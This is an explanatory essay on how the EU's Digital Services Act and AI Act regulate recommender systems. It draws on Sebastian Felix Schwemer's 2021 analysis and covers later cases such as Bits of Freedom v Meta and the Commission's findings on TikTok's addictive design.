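# Sebastian Felix Schwemer on regulating recommender systems in EU law

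## Which recommender systems EU law covers

A recommender system automatically suggests, ranks or gives prominence to items for a user, such as videos in a queue, posts in a feed or products on a shop's page. Some use the user's history or profile, while others compare items with each other or count ratings, regardless of who the user is. The European Union's main rules on recommender systems are in the Digital Services Act (DSA), Regulation (EU) 2022/2065, which governs intermediaries, meaning services that carry or store what other people put online. The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, may also apply to some of them. The European Commission proposed the DSA on 15 December 2020 and the AI Act on 21 April 2021.

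Sebastian Felix Schwemer analysed the two proposals together in *Recommender Systems in the EU: from Responsibility to Regulation* (2021), while both were still open to amendment. He presented an earlier version at FAccTRec, a workshop on responsible recommendation at that year's RecSys computing conference. Schwemer is professor of law and technology at BI Norwegian Business School, on leave from the University of Copenhagen, where he directed the Centre for Information and Innovation Law from 2022 to 2024. His BI staff page lists publications going back to a 2014 chapter on licensing music streaming services. Many of the later ones concern copyright, content moderation and the DSA.

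### A neglected subject

Schwemer wrote that EU lawmakers had treated recommender systems "rather stepmotherly". The debate about automation online had focused on content moderation, mostly on how platforms find and disable illegal material. Recommender systems, which determine what people do see, had attracted much less legislation. For companies that ran them, the main legal concern was data protection. Schwemer acknowledged that some measures existed, including a 2019 regulation on fairness towards business users, which covered how platforms rank them, and the Commission's voluntary code on disinformation.

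Schwemer supports his case that recommender systems deserve attention with usage figures that are now old. Netflix claimed in 2015 that its recommender system influenced about 80 percent of the hours its customers streamed, and YouTube attributed 70 percent of viewing time to its own system in 2018. His Spotify figure is for the wrong playlist. He credits Discover Weekly with 16 billion streams since 2016, but the page he cites is about Release Radar, and Spotify's *Five Years of Favorites From 'For the Record'* gives that number for Release Radar. Discover Weekly started in July 2015 and had reached nearly five billion streams by May 2016, as Fortune (2016) reported. For its tenth anniversary, Spotify's *Made for You, Since 2015* put the total above 100 billion. The error probably understated Discover Weekly's reach, so it doesn't weaken his argument.

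### From liability to due diligence

Under the e-Commerce Directive of 2000, the EU's earlier law on online services, the central question about a platform was whether it was liable for what a user had posted. The directive gave hosting services a liability exemption, often called a safe harbour. A host is not liable for an illegal item it stores at a user's request as long as it does not know about the item and, once it finds out, acts quickly to remove it. The rule applies to each item separately. It does not govern how a platform arranges the millions of lawful items it also holds, and it has little bearing on how far the platform's software spread an illegal item before anyone complained.

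The DSA keeps this exemption, which for hosts is in article 6. According to recital 22 of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022), a host that recommends items based on users' profiles or preferences does not for that reason alone have "specific" knowledge of illegal content. Under recital 18, a provider loses the exemption if it plays an active role that gives it knowledge of the content or control over it. A video platform that recommends an unlawful clip to a million viewers can therefore still rely on the exemption, provided that it did not know about the illegal content and removed it promptly after a notice.

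Due diligence obligations cover conduct that the liability exemption does not. They govern how a provider runs its service, whether or not it is liable for any item of content, so a platform can breach them without hosting an illegal post. Schwemer's earlier work approached the same development through content removal, notably in a 2019 article with Thomas Riis on the move from the safe harbour towards algorithmic content regulation. His later chapter, *Digital Services Act* (2023), in the *Research Handbook on EU Internet Law*, treats the final negotiated text as both an overhaul of the old exemptions and a set of new duties, and discusses how the two relate.

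The title of the 2021 article refers to a different change, concerning the people who build these systems. In computing research, "responsible recommendation" is an ideal researchers set for themselves. ACM RecSys' *FAccTRec* (2021) invited papers on social responsibility in building, evaluating and studying recommender systems, with fairness, accountability and transparency as the leading themes. Schwemer was already wary of the word "responsible". In slides dated 6 May 2021, *"Responsible" Recommender Systems & Copyright*, he put it in quotation marks, listed privacy, filter bubbles and diversity among the things it might cover, and included a shrugging emoticon on his map of the EU framework.

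By the end of the article, Schwemer was asking whether the aim had become systems that are "responsible and compliant". The two differ because he regarded compliance with binding law as only one starting point for responsibility, so a developer who satisfies every article of the DSA may still have built something unfair. The DSA may also not apply to a developer at all, so the question of scope comes before the question of duties.

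### The legal definition

Schwemer described article 2(o) of the DSA proposal as the EU's first legal definition of a recommender system. The definition is broad in most respects but narrow in one.

The system must be "fully or partially automated", so a feed in which editors pin a few items and software orders the rest qualifies. A list that a person compiles and orders entirely by hand does not qualify.

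An online platform must be using the recommender system, and that category is narrow. Article 2(h) of the European Commission's *Digital Services Act* (DSA) proposal (2020) defined an online platform as a hosting service that stores information at a user's request and disseminates it to the public. A service must do both. A cloud drive doesn't qualify because it stores customers' files without publishing them, and neither does an email provider, because it carries messages to people the sender picks. The preamble to the adopted DSA adds that a group counts as public only if anyone who asks to join is admitted automatically, without a person deciding whom to admit. A messaging app can therefore be an online platform for its open channels but not for its private chats.

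Schwemer noted that the DSA's definition of a recommender system covers both information retrieval, where the user types a query, and information filtering, where the system works from a profile without a query. Computer scientists commonly separate the two, and many would use the word "recommender" only for filtering. Under the DSA, the search box inside a video site is therefore part of a recommender system.

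A system is covered if it determines the "relative order or prominence" of what appears on the screen, even if it doesn't recommend anything in the everyday sense. Recital 62 of the proposal listed ranking, prioritising, and distinguishing items through text or other visual means as examples, so giving an item a larger picture or a label could count too.

Schwemer called the definition content-agnostic, meaning that it applies in the same way to news, songs, holiday flats and shoes. This follows the DSA's general approach, which also covers illegal content of every type in one instrument.

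The adopted definition, in article 3(s) of the DSA, is nearly the same. It adds that a recommender system may "prioritise" information as well as suggest it, which the wording about order and prominence already mostly covered. Schwemer's reading of the elements also applies to the law in force.

### Why Netflix and Spotify fall outside

On that reading, Schwemer concluded that the proposal did not cover services like Netflix and Spotify, although they run some of the best-known recommender systems. An online platform stores content at its users' request, whereas Netflix chooses and supplies its own catalogue. He thought this distinction reasonable because material on user-upload platforms may not have been vetted as Netflix titles are.

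This is a sound reason for treating illegal content differently, and the liability rules strengthen it. Under Recital 18 of the DSA, the liability exemption does not cover information that a provider supplies itself. Netflix is responsible for its catalogue under ordinary law, while a platform that hosts uploads is often not liable for them. It makes sense to require more diligence from the service that is exempt. The argument is weaker when applied to opacity, because listeners know no more about why a streaming service picked a song than viewers know about why a platform recommended an uploaded video.

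The article's flat statement about Spotify is too general for mixed services. Under recital 15 of the DSA, the rules apply service by service, so they can cover only part of a company's business. If a music service let anybody upload recordings and published them, that part could be an online platform, while the licensed catalogue would remain outside the rules. The DSA makes an exception for public features that are minor and purely ancillary and that cannot, for technical reasons, work without the main service. The preamble gives the example of an online newspaper's comments section. A social network cannot use the exception for its comments, because they are not a minor feature of the service.

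### The 45 million line

The proposal also limited its specific duties on recommender systems, in article 29, to very large online platforms (VLOPs), those with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU. A smaller platform had no duties under that article, even if its system met the legal definition of a recommender system.

The freedom-of-expression group ARTICLE 19 (the name does not refer to article 19 of the DSA) objected. Schwemer reports that civil society critics thought the rules set a low bar and should apply to every online platform. In *Regulation of recommender systems in the EU* (2021), ARTICLE 19 also asked the European Parliament for more diverse exposure to content and for the unbundling of hosting from curation, so that the company storing posts need not be the one ranking them. The group's proposed amendment, *Digital Services Act* (2021), was based on the complaint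 that platforms disclosed very little about how their systems worked, and that outsiders could not examine whether those systems promoted harmful material or hid legitimate content.

That complaint applies to platforms of any size, since a user of a mid-sized platform is as uninformed as a user of a giant one. Size matters more for harm to society, which depends partly on how many people a system reaches. Schwemer asked whether the proposed rules would not be just as relevant to "regular" platforms.

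The legislature split the duties along roughly these lines. Article 27 of the DSA, on transparency, applies to online platforms generally. Article 38, which requires an option that does not rely on profiling the user, and the duties on systemic risk apply only to the very large services. In *Action Recommended*, on Verfassungsblog, Gahntz and Pershan (2023) described article 27 as a baseline with further obligations on top. Splitting the duties this way widened the reach of the recommender rules more than any other change to the proposal.

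Article 19 of the DSA exempts micro and small enterprises from most of the baseline rules for online platforms. The EU's standard definition covers firms with fewer than 50 staff and an annual turnover or balance sheet of no more than €10 million. A firm that outgrows the category has another twelve months before the rules apply. The exemption does not apply to platforms designated as VLOPs, however small the company.

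The legislature also added very large online search engines, a category missing from Schwemer's account of the proposal. These services search, in principle, the whole web, unlike a search box inside a platform. Article 38 in force covers them, in line with the European Parliament's summary of the deal, although the text that Parliament and Council had before them on 21 September 2022 confined the article to platforms. The drafting is untidy, since the definition in article 3(s) still refers only to systems that an online platform uses, and article 27 does not mention search engines.

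A service that reaches 45 million users takes on the extra duties only if the Commission designates it under article 33 of the DSA. The duties begin four months after the Commission notifies the provider. The threshold represents a tenth of the EU's population, and the Commission must adjust it if the population changes by 5 percent or more. A service loses its designation after a full year below the threshold.

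Schwemer expected the rules to catch "a handful" of platforms, and his examples were the social media platforms YouTube, Facebook, Twitter, Instagram and TikTok. By February 2026, the list also included Booking.com, the shopping sites Zalando, AliExpress, Temu and Shein, and several pornography sites (Peers 2026, *Digital Services Act*). Shops qualify because they host listings from outside traders; a retailer selling only its own stock would be in the same position as Netflix. Amazon argued before the EU's General Court that online shops present no systemic risk. The court disagreed, pointing to illegal content in online marketplaces, and accepted that larger companies pose bigger risks and may face stricter rules. Zalando also lost its challenge to designation. Both companies' appeals were still pending in February 2026.

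Anyone reading the 2021 article beside the law needs a table matching the old article numbers to the new ones, because almost all of them changed. EUR-Lex (2026), the EU's official law database, lists the DSA as in force, with a March 2026 correction that does not affect the English version.

| Subject | DSA proposal | DSA | Whom the DSA article binds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition of online platform | art. 2(h) | art. 3(i) | (definition) |
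| Definition of recommender system | art. 2(o) | art. 3(s) | (definition) |
| Terms and conditions | art. 12 | art. 14 | All intermediary services |
| Reasons for restricting content | art. 15 | art. 17 | Hosting services |
| Main parameters of recommender systems | art. 29 | art. 27 | Online platforms, except micro and small firms |
| Non-profiling option | art. 29(1) | art. 38 | Very large platforms and search engines |
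| Size threshold | art. 25 | art. 33 | Very large platforms and search engines |
| Risk assessment | art. 26 | art. 34 | Very large platforms and search engines |
| Risk mitigation | art. 27 | art. 35 | Very large platforms and search engines |
| Data access for regulators and researchers | art. 31 | art. 40 | Very large platforms and search engines |

Articles 27 and 29 are the most likely to mislead readers. Article 29 of the proposal was about recommender systems, but in the DSA the article on recommender transparency is article 27. Article 27 of the proposal was about reducing systemic risks, and article 29 of the DSA exempts small online marketplaces from certain rules about traders.

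### Four example services

Four hypothetical services illustrate which recommender systems EU law covers. All four rank or suggest items automatically and have users in the EU. Under article 2 of the DSA, territorial scope depends on where the users are, not where the company is based.

A video-sharing platform with 60 million monthly users in the EU, for example, falls within the scope of both the proposal and the DSA. It is an online platform because members of the public upload videos and it shows them to everyone, and its feed and search box are recommender systems. Under the proposal, all the duties in article 29 would have applied to it. Under the DSA, the article 27 duties apply whether or not the Commission designates it, and the rest apply from four months after the Commission notifies it of its designation.

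A second video-sharing platform works in the same way but has 5 million monthly users and a staff of 200. Its feed met the definition in the proposal, but article 29 of that draft would have required nothing of it. Under the DSA, it must comply with article 27. If it had 30 employees and a turnover of €4 million, it would be exempt, even with the same audience, because the exemption depends on the size of the firm.

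A music streaming service that licenses its whole catalogue from record companies and accepts no uploads from the public falls outside the recommender rules of both the proposed and the adopted Digital Services Act (DSA). This holds no matter how many listeners it has or how closely it profiles them. Even with more than 45 million users, it could not be designated as very large, because only online platforms and search engines can be.

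The last service is a case-search tool for courts. A supplier loads judgments into a database, and judges enter a question to get a ranked list of precedents. Schwemer himself used case search as an example in a footnote and placed it outside the DSA proposal. The adopted DSA doesn't cover the tool either, because the supplier doesn't store the judgments at its users' request and a tool that searches only one database isn't a search engine as the DSA defines it. Under the AI Act, coverage depends instead on what the judges use the tool for.

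## What platforms must tell users and what choice they must offer

Schwemer distinguished two duties that Article 29 of the DSA proposal would have imposed on very large online platforms: a transparency duty and a duty to offer a choice. Platforms would have had to describe in their terms and conditions the main parameters of their recommender systems, meaning the criteria that mainly determine what users see. They would also have had to give users at least one option that did not rely on profiling them.

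The second duty was awkwardly drafted as one of the options that a platform had to describe under the first, so a lawyer could have argued that the article only required platforms to describe the option, not that they offer it. Article 38 of the DSA removes this doubt by making the non-profiling option a separate duty, which applies to each recommender system that a very large service uses. The Polish digital rights group Panoptykon pointed out in *DSA Polish translation needs correction* (2023) that the official Polish translation missed the extension of article 27 to smaller platforms.

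### What counts as a main parameter

Schwemer's first criticism was that the proposal never defined "main parameters". He expected the meaning to depend on context and to leave platforms some discretion. Article 27(2) of the DSA narrows that discretion. Platforms must explain why the system suggests certain information, giving at least the most significant criteria and "the reasons for the relative importance of those parameters", as reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*. A bare list of criteria is not enough, because a platform can hardly give reasons for their relative importance without saying which ones matter more.

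Article 27 still leaves much to the platform. The law firm Freshfields, in *DSA decoded 10*, gives watch history, time spent, location and user ratings as examples of parameters, and notes that a platform need not describe every one it uses. The article does not require numerical weights. The European Parliament wanted a longer list that included the objectives a system was optimised for. The final text leaves out these objectives, so a platform can name watch history as a criterion without clearly stating that it uses watch history to keep people watching.

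His second criticism was that the proposal did not make clear whether a platform had to say who, besides itself and its users, could affect the parameters. His example was Spotify, which in 2020 began letting rights holders influence recommendations. Spotify's licensed catalogue falls outside the DSA, but a video platform could make the same arrangement with record labels. The Commission said in its impact assessment that transparency would help people detect discriminatory practices, and Schwemer inferred from this that the duty should cover third parties. He asked the legislature to clarify the point, but it did not. Under article 27, a platform would have to disclose a label's request for promotion if the request were among the most significant criteria, but the article does not expressly require the platform to name the label. If the label paid for the promotion, the DSA's separate rules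 on marking advertisements might apply.

The third criticism still holds in full. Schwemer observed that platforms would only have to give a general description in their terms, without explaining any particular recommendation. Article 27(2) requires an explanation of why "certain information" is suggested, but that explanation belongs in the terms and conditions, which are the same for everybody. Schwemer contrasted this with the treatment of removals, where a platform must give a statement of reasons to someone whose video it takes down. It owes no such statement to someone it repeatedly shows the same video.

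The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which advises the EU institutions on data protection, recommended presenting the description separately from the terms, because these are usually too long and legalistic for ordinary users. The DSA kept it in the terms. Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights organisation, later complained that Meta had put its explanations on separate pages, several clicks away from the terms. According to its *Uittreksel voor het Centraal Register voor Collectieve Acties* (2025), an extract from its summons against Meta, those pages listed only some signals, in vague language, and did not give their relative importance. A short description in the terms with a link to a fuller page would meet both concerns.

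### Demotion and fundamental rights

Article 12 of the proposal, now article 14 of the DSA, requires every intermediary to explain in its terms what restrictions it imposes on users' content. The intermediary must apply those restrictions diligently, objectively and proportionately, with due regard for users' fundamental rights. If that duty covered recommendations, a platform would have to consider freedom of expression whenever it ranked a feed. Schwemer thought the duty probably did not cover them, because the article concerned restrictions, which he equated with disabling content.

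That equation is too narrow, because both the proposal and the DSA define content moderation to include measures that affect the visibility of content, and both list demotion as an example. Schwemer quoted the start of the proposal's definition in a footnote but stopped before the list of measures. A recommender system is the obvious tool for demoting content. When a platform decides a post breaks its rules on health misinformation and shows it to fewer people in the feed, it is imposing a restriction, and article 14 applies. Article 17 of the DSA also entitles the person who posted it to a statement of reasons.

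Schwemer's reading holds for ordinary ranking. A cookery video has not been restricted in this sense if it ranks low because the system predicts that few people will watch it.

A harder case in his article is YouTube's 2019 announcement that it would reduce recommendations of "borderline content", which comes close to breaking its rules without doing so. Article 17 covers demotion on the ground that content is illegal or incompatible with the platform's terms, and borderline videos, as YouTube describes them, are neither. Article 14 is the better basis for a challenge because it refers more broadly to any restrictions on information that users provide. But an uploader would struggle to bring one, since a fall in views could result from either deliberate demotion or viewers losing interest.

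### What a feed can use without profiling

The DSA uses the definition of profiling in article 4(4) of the GDPR, which covers automated processing of personal data to evaluate or predict aspects of a person, such as their interests or behaviour. A feed can therefore be quite elaborate and still count as non-profiling if it does not process personal data in this way.

Without profiling, a platform can sort videos by upload time, total views or average rating, because none of these depends on who is watching. It can also match the words of a search. The list of accounts a user follows is personal data, but a feed that only shows the latest posts from those accounts should still qualify, because it carries out the user's instruction. If the system infers from the same list that the user likes cycling and adds cycling videos from accounts the user doesn't follow, it is profiling, because it is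 predicting an interest.

Schwemer mentioned that the duty might affect nearest-neighbour methods. One common version finds users whose histories resemble yours and recommends what they liked, which is profiling. Another version compares items, for example by suggesting videos on the same subject as the one now playing. This version doesn't need the viewer's history, so it can probably stay in a non-profiling option if the system doesn't also personalise the results.

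### Whether profiling should be the default

The DSA lets a platform turn profiling on by default and leave users to turn it off. Schwemer reports that the EDPS had wanted very large platforms to profile people for recommendations only if they opted in. It argued that this followed from the GDPR's principles of data minimisation and data protection by design and by default. The EDPS also wanted users to be able to delete their profiles easily and to customise feeds by simple criteria such as time or topic. Panoptykon supported the opt-in rule.

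Christel Schaldemose, the MEP who led Parliament's work on the DSA, proposed that the law require personalised recommendations to be off unless a user asked for them, but her plan failed to win support, as Bertuzzi (2021) reported in *The effect of the Digital Services Act (DSA) on recommender systems*.

The case for opt-in is strong if most people never change their settings, because an option that few people find gives little protection. Opt-in would not have ended personalisation, because platforms could have asked users to switch it on and many might have agreed. Even the regulator has a poor understanding of how many people use the existing option. Fabbri (2026), in *Ineffective by design*, reports that in August 2025 the Commission invited bids for research on, among other things, how often users switch to a non-profiling system.

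### Advertising

Scholars disagree about whether article 38 also applies to advertising. If it does, a user who turned off profiling would stop seeing targeted ads as well as a personalised feed. The definition of a recommender system supports this wider reading because it covers automated systems that suggest or prioritise "specific information", with no exception for information someone has paid to promote.

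Other parts of the DSA support the narrower reading. Article 34 lists recommender systems and systems for selecting advertisements as separate items in the risk assessment. Article 26 bans ads that rely on profiling with sensitive data, such as health or political opinions, and Article 28 bans profiled ads aimed at minors. These specific bans suggest that the legislature meant to leave other profiled advertising to the GDPR. The narrower reading therefore seems better, although it means that users who choose a chronological feed can still see profiled ads between the posts.

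### Bits of Freedom v Meta

The best evidence of how the two duties work in practice comes from the Netherlands, where about 9.9 million people use Facebook and 8.2 million use Instagram. Meta had offered chronological feeds on both since March 2022, but Bits of Freedom complained that people could not easily find them or keep them on. The profiled feed returned whenever users closed and reopened the app or opened their direct messages.

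Golunova (2025) recounts in *Dutch court orders Meta to ensure Dutch users' right* that the organisation and other European groups complained to the Irish regulator in April 2025, because Meta's European company is based in Dublin. The organisation then sued in Amsterdam on 8 September, seven weeks before a national election, using a fast procedure for urgent cases. It relied on articles 27 and 38, and on article 25, which prohibits dark patterns, interfaces that manipulate users or impair their ability to choose freely.

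In its ruling of 2 October 2025, the Amsterdam District Court examined Meta's apps screen by screen to see whether users could reach the non-profiling option directly from where the ranking happened. The findings below follow the CADE Project's summary, *Amsterdam court orders Meta to make no-profiling feeds easy to choose*.

| Screen | Directly accessible? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram home, iOS and web | Yes | Users could switch on the screen itself |
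| Instagram home, Android | No | The switch was behind the logo |
| Instagram Reels (short videos) | No | The switch was hidden or appeared only after swiping |
| Facebook home | No | The chronological feed was in a separate menu |
| Facebook Reels | No | There was no non-profiling option |
| Comments on both services | Yes | Users could change the order on the screen itself |

A change in drafting helped the claimant here. The proposal had required only "an easily accessible functionality" for switching. Article 27(3) of the DSA requires direct and easy access from the section of the interface where the platform prioritises the information, so Facebook cannot make users go through its menu. Because article 38 applies to each recommender system, a chronological home feed could not make up for the missing option in Reels. The law firm DLA Piper notes in *The Amsterdam court putting the DSA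 into practice* (2025) that a search page could not do so either.

The court also held that a user's choice of feed must last. Article 27(3) lets users select their "preferred option", and the judge rejected the argument that users withdraw that preference by moving to another part of the app. Having to choose again each time led to "choice fatigue", which made the automatic reset a dark pattern. This is the most important part of the ruling for other companies, because article 27(3) binds any online platform that offers more than one version of its feed, except exempt small firms. Under the opt-in rule the EDPS wanted, a reset to the default would have returned users to the feed without profiling.

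Bits of Freedom did not get everything it asked for. In this fast procedure, the judge refused to order a "Profiled" label, a pop-up notice or a fuller account of the parameters, so the ruling leaves open how much detail article 27(2) requires. Bits of Freedom had also objected that the chronological feed lacked functions such as direct access to messages, but the judge did not decide whether that was lawful because the organisation had not asked for an order about it.

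Meta had two weeks to comply, with a penalty of €100,000 a day up to €5 million. It told the court that the changes would take six to twelve months and that any order should lapse after the election. Fabbri infers from these two arguments that Meta did not intend to comply at all. That goes further than the evidence, because a company could make both arguments and still intend to comply, and the appeal judges accepted that two weeks was unrealistic. On 28 October, the day before the vote, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal (2025) suspended enforcement until the end of the year. The lower court had ordered the changes partly because of the election, but Dutch voters went through it without them.

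Meta introduced the changes on 6 January 2026, about three months after the ruling and well within its own estimate. About 4 percent of users had to wait until mid-March while it dealt with bugs. Shortly before the appeal hearing, Meta withdrew its objections to the finding that it had broken the DSA, saying it would contest the point in full proceedings instead. On 10 March the Amsterdam Court of Appeal (2026) upheld the orders and doubled the maximum penalty to €10 million. It rejected Bits of Freedom's complaint about the small "v" beside "For You" on Instagram because it thought people would recognise the symbol as a drop-down menu.

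Meta then took the case to the Dutch Supreme Court, as Bits of Freedom announced on 21 May. The case was still pending when Fabbri wrote in July. The orders protect only users in the Netherlands, and they were made in provisional proceedings, so a court could still decide differently after a full hearing. Meta has argued that the Commission and European regulators should decide the matter, not national courts. But the Commission had issued no official interpretation of article 27(3) by July 2026, so the Amsterdam judgment is the most detailed guide to what the switch should look like.

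### Shein and AliExpress

The Commission applies these duties to product recommendations in online shops as well as to news and political posts. On 17 February 2026 it opened formal proceedings against Shein, partly over the transparency of the systems that suggest products to shoppers. Its announcement, *Commission launches investigation into Shein under the Digital Services Act* (2026), refers to the main parameters of these systems and to an easily accessible non-profiling option for each one. Opening proceedings does not establish an infringement.

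Such a case can end without a fine. AliExpress faced similar proceedings and on 18 June 2025 gave the Commission binding commitments, including an opt-out from personalisation and clearer information on how it ranks products, according to the CADE Project's *AliExpress agrees to binding EU rules on data and transparency*.

### The two video platforms

The larger of the two hypothetical video platforms, with 60 million monthly users in the EU, has both duties once its designation takes effect. Suppose that its terms contain this passage:

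> We use signals such as your activity and the popularity of content to show you the videos that matter most to you. You can manage your experience in Settings.

This would not satisfy article 27. "Activity" could mean anything from a search to a pause in scrolling, and the passage gives no order of importance and no reasons for one. It also leaves users to guess what they can change. A better version might read:

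> The home feed ranks videos by how long we predict you will watch them. The prediction depends mostly on the videos you have watched to the end, then on the channels you follow, and then on how long other people watched the video. Your own viewing counts most because what people have watched has been the best guide to what they watch next. Channels cannot pay for a higher place. You can tap "Newest" at the top of the feed to see only the newest videos from channels you follow. We will keep that setting until you change it.

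This text would probably be enough for the home feed, although no court has yet ruled on one like it. The first sentence and the one about payment go beyond what article 27 clearly requires. The first states the objective, which Parliament wanted platforms to disclose, and the one about payment answers Schwemer's question about outside influence.

The platform needs a similar description for its search box and for the queue of videos that play next, unless they work the same way. It also needs to offer a version of each without profiling. Search could rank results by how well they match the query, and the queue could continue with videos from the same channel.

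The smaller platform, with 5 million users and 200 staff, must describe its main parameters just as clearly. It need not offer the "Newest" feed, and may tell its users that the profiled feed is the only one. If it offers a choice, article 27(3) requires a switch on the feed itself. On the Amsterdam court's reading, the platform must also remember the user's choice.

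## Assessing and reducing systemic risks

The duties to explain a feed and offer an alternative mostly help users who read the terms or change their settings, while Articles 34 and 35 of the DSA also protect people who do neither. At least once a year, very large platforms and search engines must look for systemic risks, meaning kinds of harm to society that the DSA lists, and reduce the ones they find. They must also do an extra assessment before launching any feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks. An independent auditor checks the work, and the Commission can fine a provider up to 6 percent of its worldwide annual turnover for a breach.

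### Identifying the risks

Article 26 of the DSA proposal listed three categories of risk. Article 34 of the DSA has four.

| DSA proposal, article 26 | DSA, article 34 |
|---|---|
| Spread of illegal content | Spread of illegal content |
| Negative effects on fundamental rights | The same, with media pluralism, data protection and consumer protection among the rights named |
| Intentional manipulation of the service that affects public health, minors, civic discourse, elections or public security | Negative effects on civic discourse, elections and public security |
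| No separate category | Negative effects relating to gender-based violence, public health and minors, and serious harm to physical and mental well-being |

The most important change for recommender systems concerns manipulation. The proposal's third category covered harm to minors or public health only if it came from intentional manipulation, for example by a network of fake accounts. It would not have covered a feed that steered teenagers towards extreme dieting videos because they kept watching them. The platform might still have had to consider that feed under the rights of the child, but the argument would have been less direct. In article 34, manipulation is only one factor that can make a risk worse, so the harm can also come from a recommender system that works as its designers intended.

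The DSA also names the design of a service as a source of risk, whereas the proposal mentioned only its functioning and use. The legislature dropped the word "significant" before "systemic risks". A platform therefore can't leave out a systemic risk just by calling it minor. It can give a minor risk less attention, because the assessment takes account of how severe and how probable each harm is.

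### Lawful content and private rules

The next step is to work out how the recommender system influences each risk. Schwemer gave the example of a system that promotes pirated works or illegal hate speech. He observed that the duty also seemed to cover "lawful, but awful" material such as disinformation.

Recital 84 of the adopted DSA confirms this. Platforms should also consider information that is not illegal but contributes to a systemic risk, though they don't necessarily have to remove it. The European Board for Digital Services (2026), which brings together national regulators, warned in its second yearly report that civic discourse is "not a catch-all category" for unpleasant or adversarial speech. Some civil society groups told the Board that hiding political posts can itself harm civic discourse.

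In practice the duty covers more than Schwemer's phrase suggests. The Board quotes TikTok's 2025 risk assessment, which describes "Concentrated Content" as content that may be fine to view occasionally but is a problem if viewed repeatedly. According to the Board, a feed designed for engagement can lead to addiction-like behaviour even when none of the content is harmful. Moderators then have nothing to remove, so the platform has to change the recommender system or the interface around it.

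Schwemer also suggested that platforms' own rules could help set the standard for systemic risk, because article 26(2) of the proposal required platforms to consider the rapid and wide spread of content that was illegal or incompatible with their terms. (His footnote cites article 26(1) for this requirement.) If he was right, a platform might reduce its duties by relaxing its rules.

Article 34(2) of the DSA still refers to platforms' terms, but the adopted law limits the effect of that reference. Content that breaches the terms counts in the risk assessment only if it influences one of the four categories of risk. The platform must also assess the terms themselves and how it enforces them. For example, if a video platform deleted its rule against promoting self-harm, videos promoting it would no longer breach the terms, but the platform would have to assess whether deleting the rule had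 put minors at risk.

Platforms rely more on their own judgement when they score risks. *Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures* (Watolla, 2026) compares the first two rounds of reports from social media platforms. Snapchat rates severity on three levels, Pinterest on four, and Meta, TikTok, LinkedIn and X on five, while Google uses no scale. X considers whether a harm can be remedied, and Meta considers who suffers it. Many platforms score risks both before and after accounting for their safety measures. Meta rated child sexual abuse material on Facebook at tier 5 before its measures and tier 2 after them, and Pinterest's rating of its risk from illegal content fell from medium to low.

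These scores can't be used to tell which service is safer, because each company decides what counts as severe and how much credit to give its own measures. This leaves more room for private standards than the wording that worried Schwemer.

### Choosing the measures

Article 35 of the DSA requires "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against the risks a platform has found. Like article 27 of the proposal, it lists changes to recommender systems among these measures. Schwemer complained that the details of both the assessment and the measures remained vague. The proposal did not explain how a platform should change its recommender system, and the impact assessment he consulted referred only to how platforms design and maintain such systems.

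Some vagueness is sensible, because an online shop and a video platform need different measures. But a provider may not find out that its choice was inadequate until the Commission objects. Schwemer noted that, under the proposal, a board would address this by publishing best practices every year. The Board has published two reports, in November 2025 and July 2026, but neither singles out a best practice.

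Watolla criticised the first report for listing measures without judging whether they were reasonable, proportionate or effective, and for not showing which evidence supported which claim. Both criticisms are fair, but she is wrong to say that the Board covered only risks that had already materialised. In the sentence she quotes, the Board said that it was *not* giving an overview of such risks.

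The second report is better organised. It draws on assessments from 23 platforms and two search engines, groups measures by type of service and names the 33 organisations that submitted evidence. The Board still declined to evaluate the measures and said that nothing in the report was guidance on complying with articles 34 and 35. It warned, however, that a measure may be common because it is cheap, and that screen-time tools don't necessarily work just because platforms offer them.

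Several of the measures it lists concern recommender systems. Platforms can let users ask for more or less of a topic, reset their profiles or switch to a chronological feed, which may also serve as the non-profiling option. They can also rank content by something other than engagement, or turn autoplay off by default for minors. Providers can choose from these measures, but the Board doesn't say which of them would satisfy article 35.

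Schwemer also reported a more basic criticism from Natali Helberger and colleagues, who wrote about news recommenders. They objected that the proposal overlooked the good these systems could do in a democracy and gave platforms no incentive to build systems that would serve public values such as media diversity in the longer term.

The adopted DSA only partly addresses them. Article 34 requires a platform to consider whether its feed damages media pluralism. If it does, showing people a wider range of news sources could be a suitable measure. But a platform whose feed doesn't damage pluralism has no duty under these articles to make the feed more diverse, and gets no reward for doing so.

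### The cases against TikTok and Meta

The Commission's enforcement has given platforms more specific information than the Board's reports have, though most of it is provisional. After opening formal proceedings, the Commission may issue preliminary findings, which the company can contest. It can decide that the company broke the law only after that. It made its first such decision under the risk assessment rules on 28 May 2026, when it concluded that the shopping site Temu had failed to diligently assess the risk of illegal products on its platform. The Commission's findings on TikTok's and Meta's feeds are still preliminary.

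On 6 February 2026 the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok had not adequately assessed how infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and its personalised recommender system could harm users' well-being. According to *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (European Commission, 2026), TikTok had disregarded evidence such as how long minors used the app at night and how often people opened it. The screen-time tools were easy to dismiss, and parental controls took time and skill to set up. The Commission wanted TikTok to disable infinite scroll over time, introduce effective screen-time breaks and adapt the recommender system. TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*).

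Meta received similar preliminary findings on 10 July. According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026), even the time limits that Meta switched on by default for teenagers were easy to dismiss. The Commission wanted autoplay and infinite scroll off by default and a "less engagement-oriented" recommender system. In a statement quoted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre in *European Commission issues preliminary finding* (2026), Meta disagreed, saying the findings did not accurately reflect its steps to protect teenagers.

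Four days later, Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026) called the legal basis of the Meta finding contestable. The Commission has a good argument that addictive design can be a systemic risk, since recital 83 of the DSA mentions interfaces that may stimulate behavioural addictions. Its power to insist on a particular remedy is less clear. Article 35 lets providers choose their own measures, as long as these are reasonable, proportionate and effective, and the Commission itself introduced its proposed changes with "for instance". A platform should therefore be able to keep infinite scroll if it can prove that another measure reduces compulsive use.

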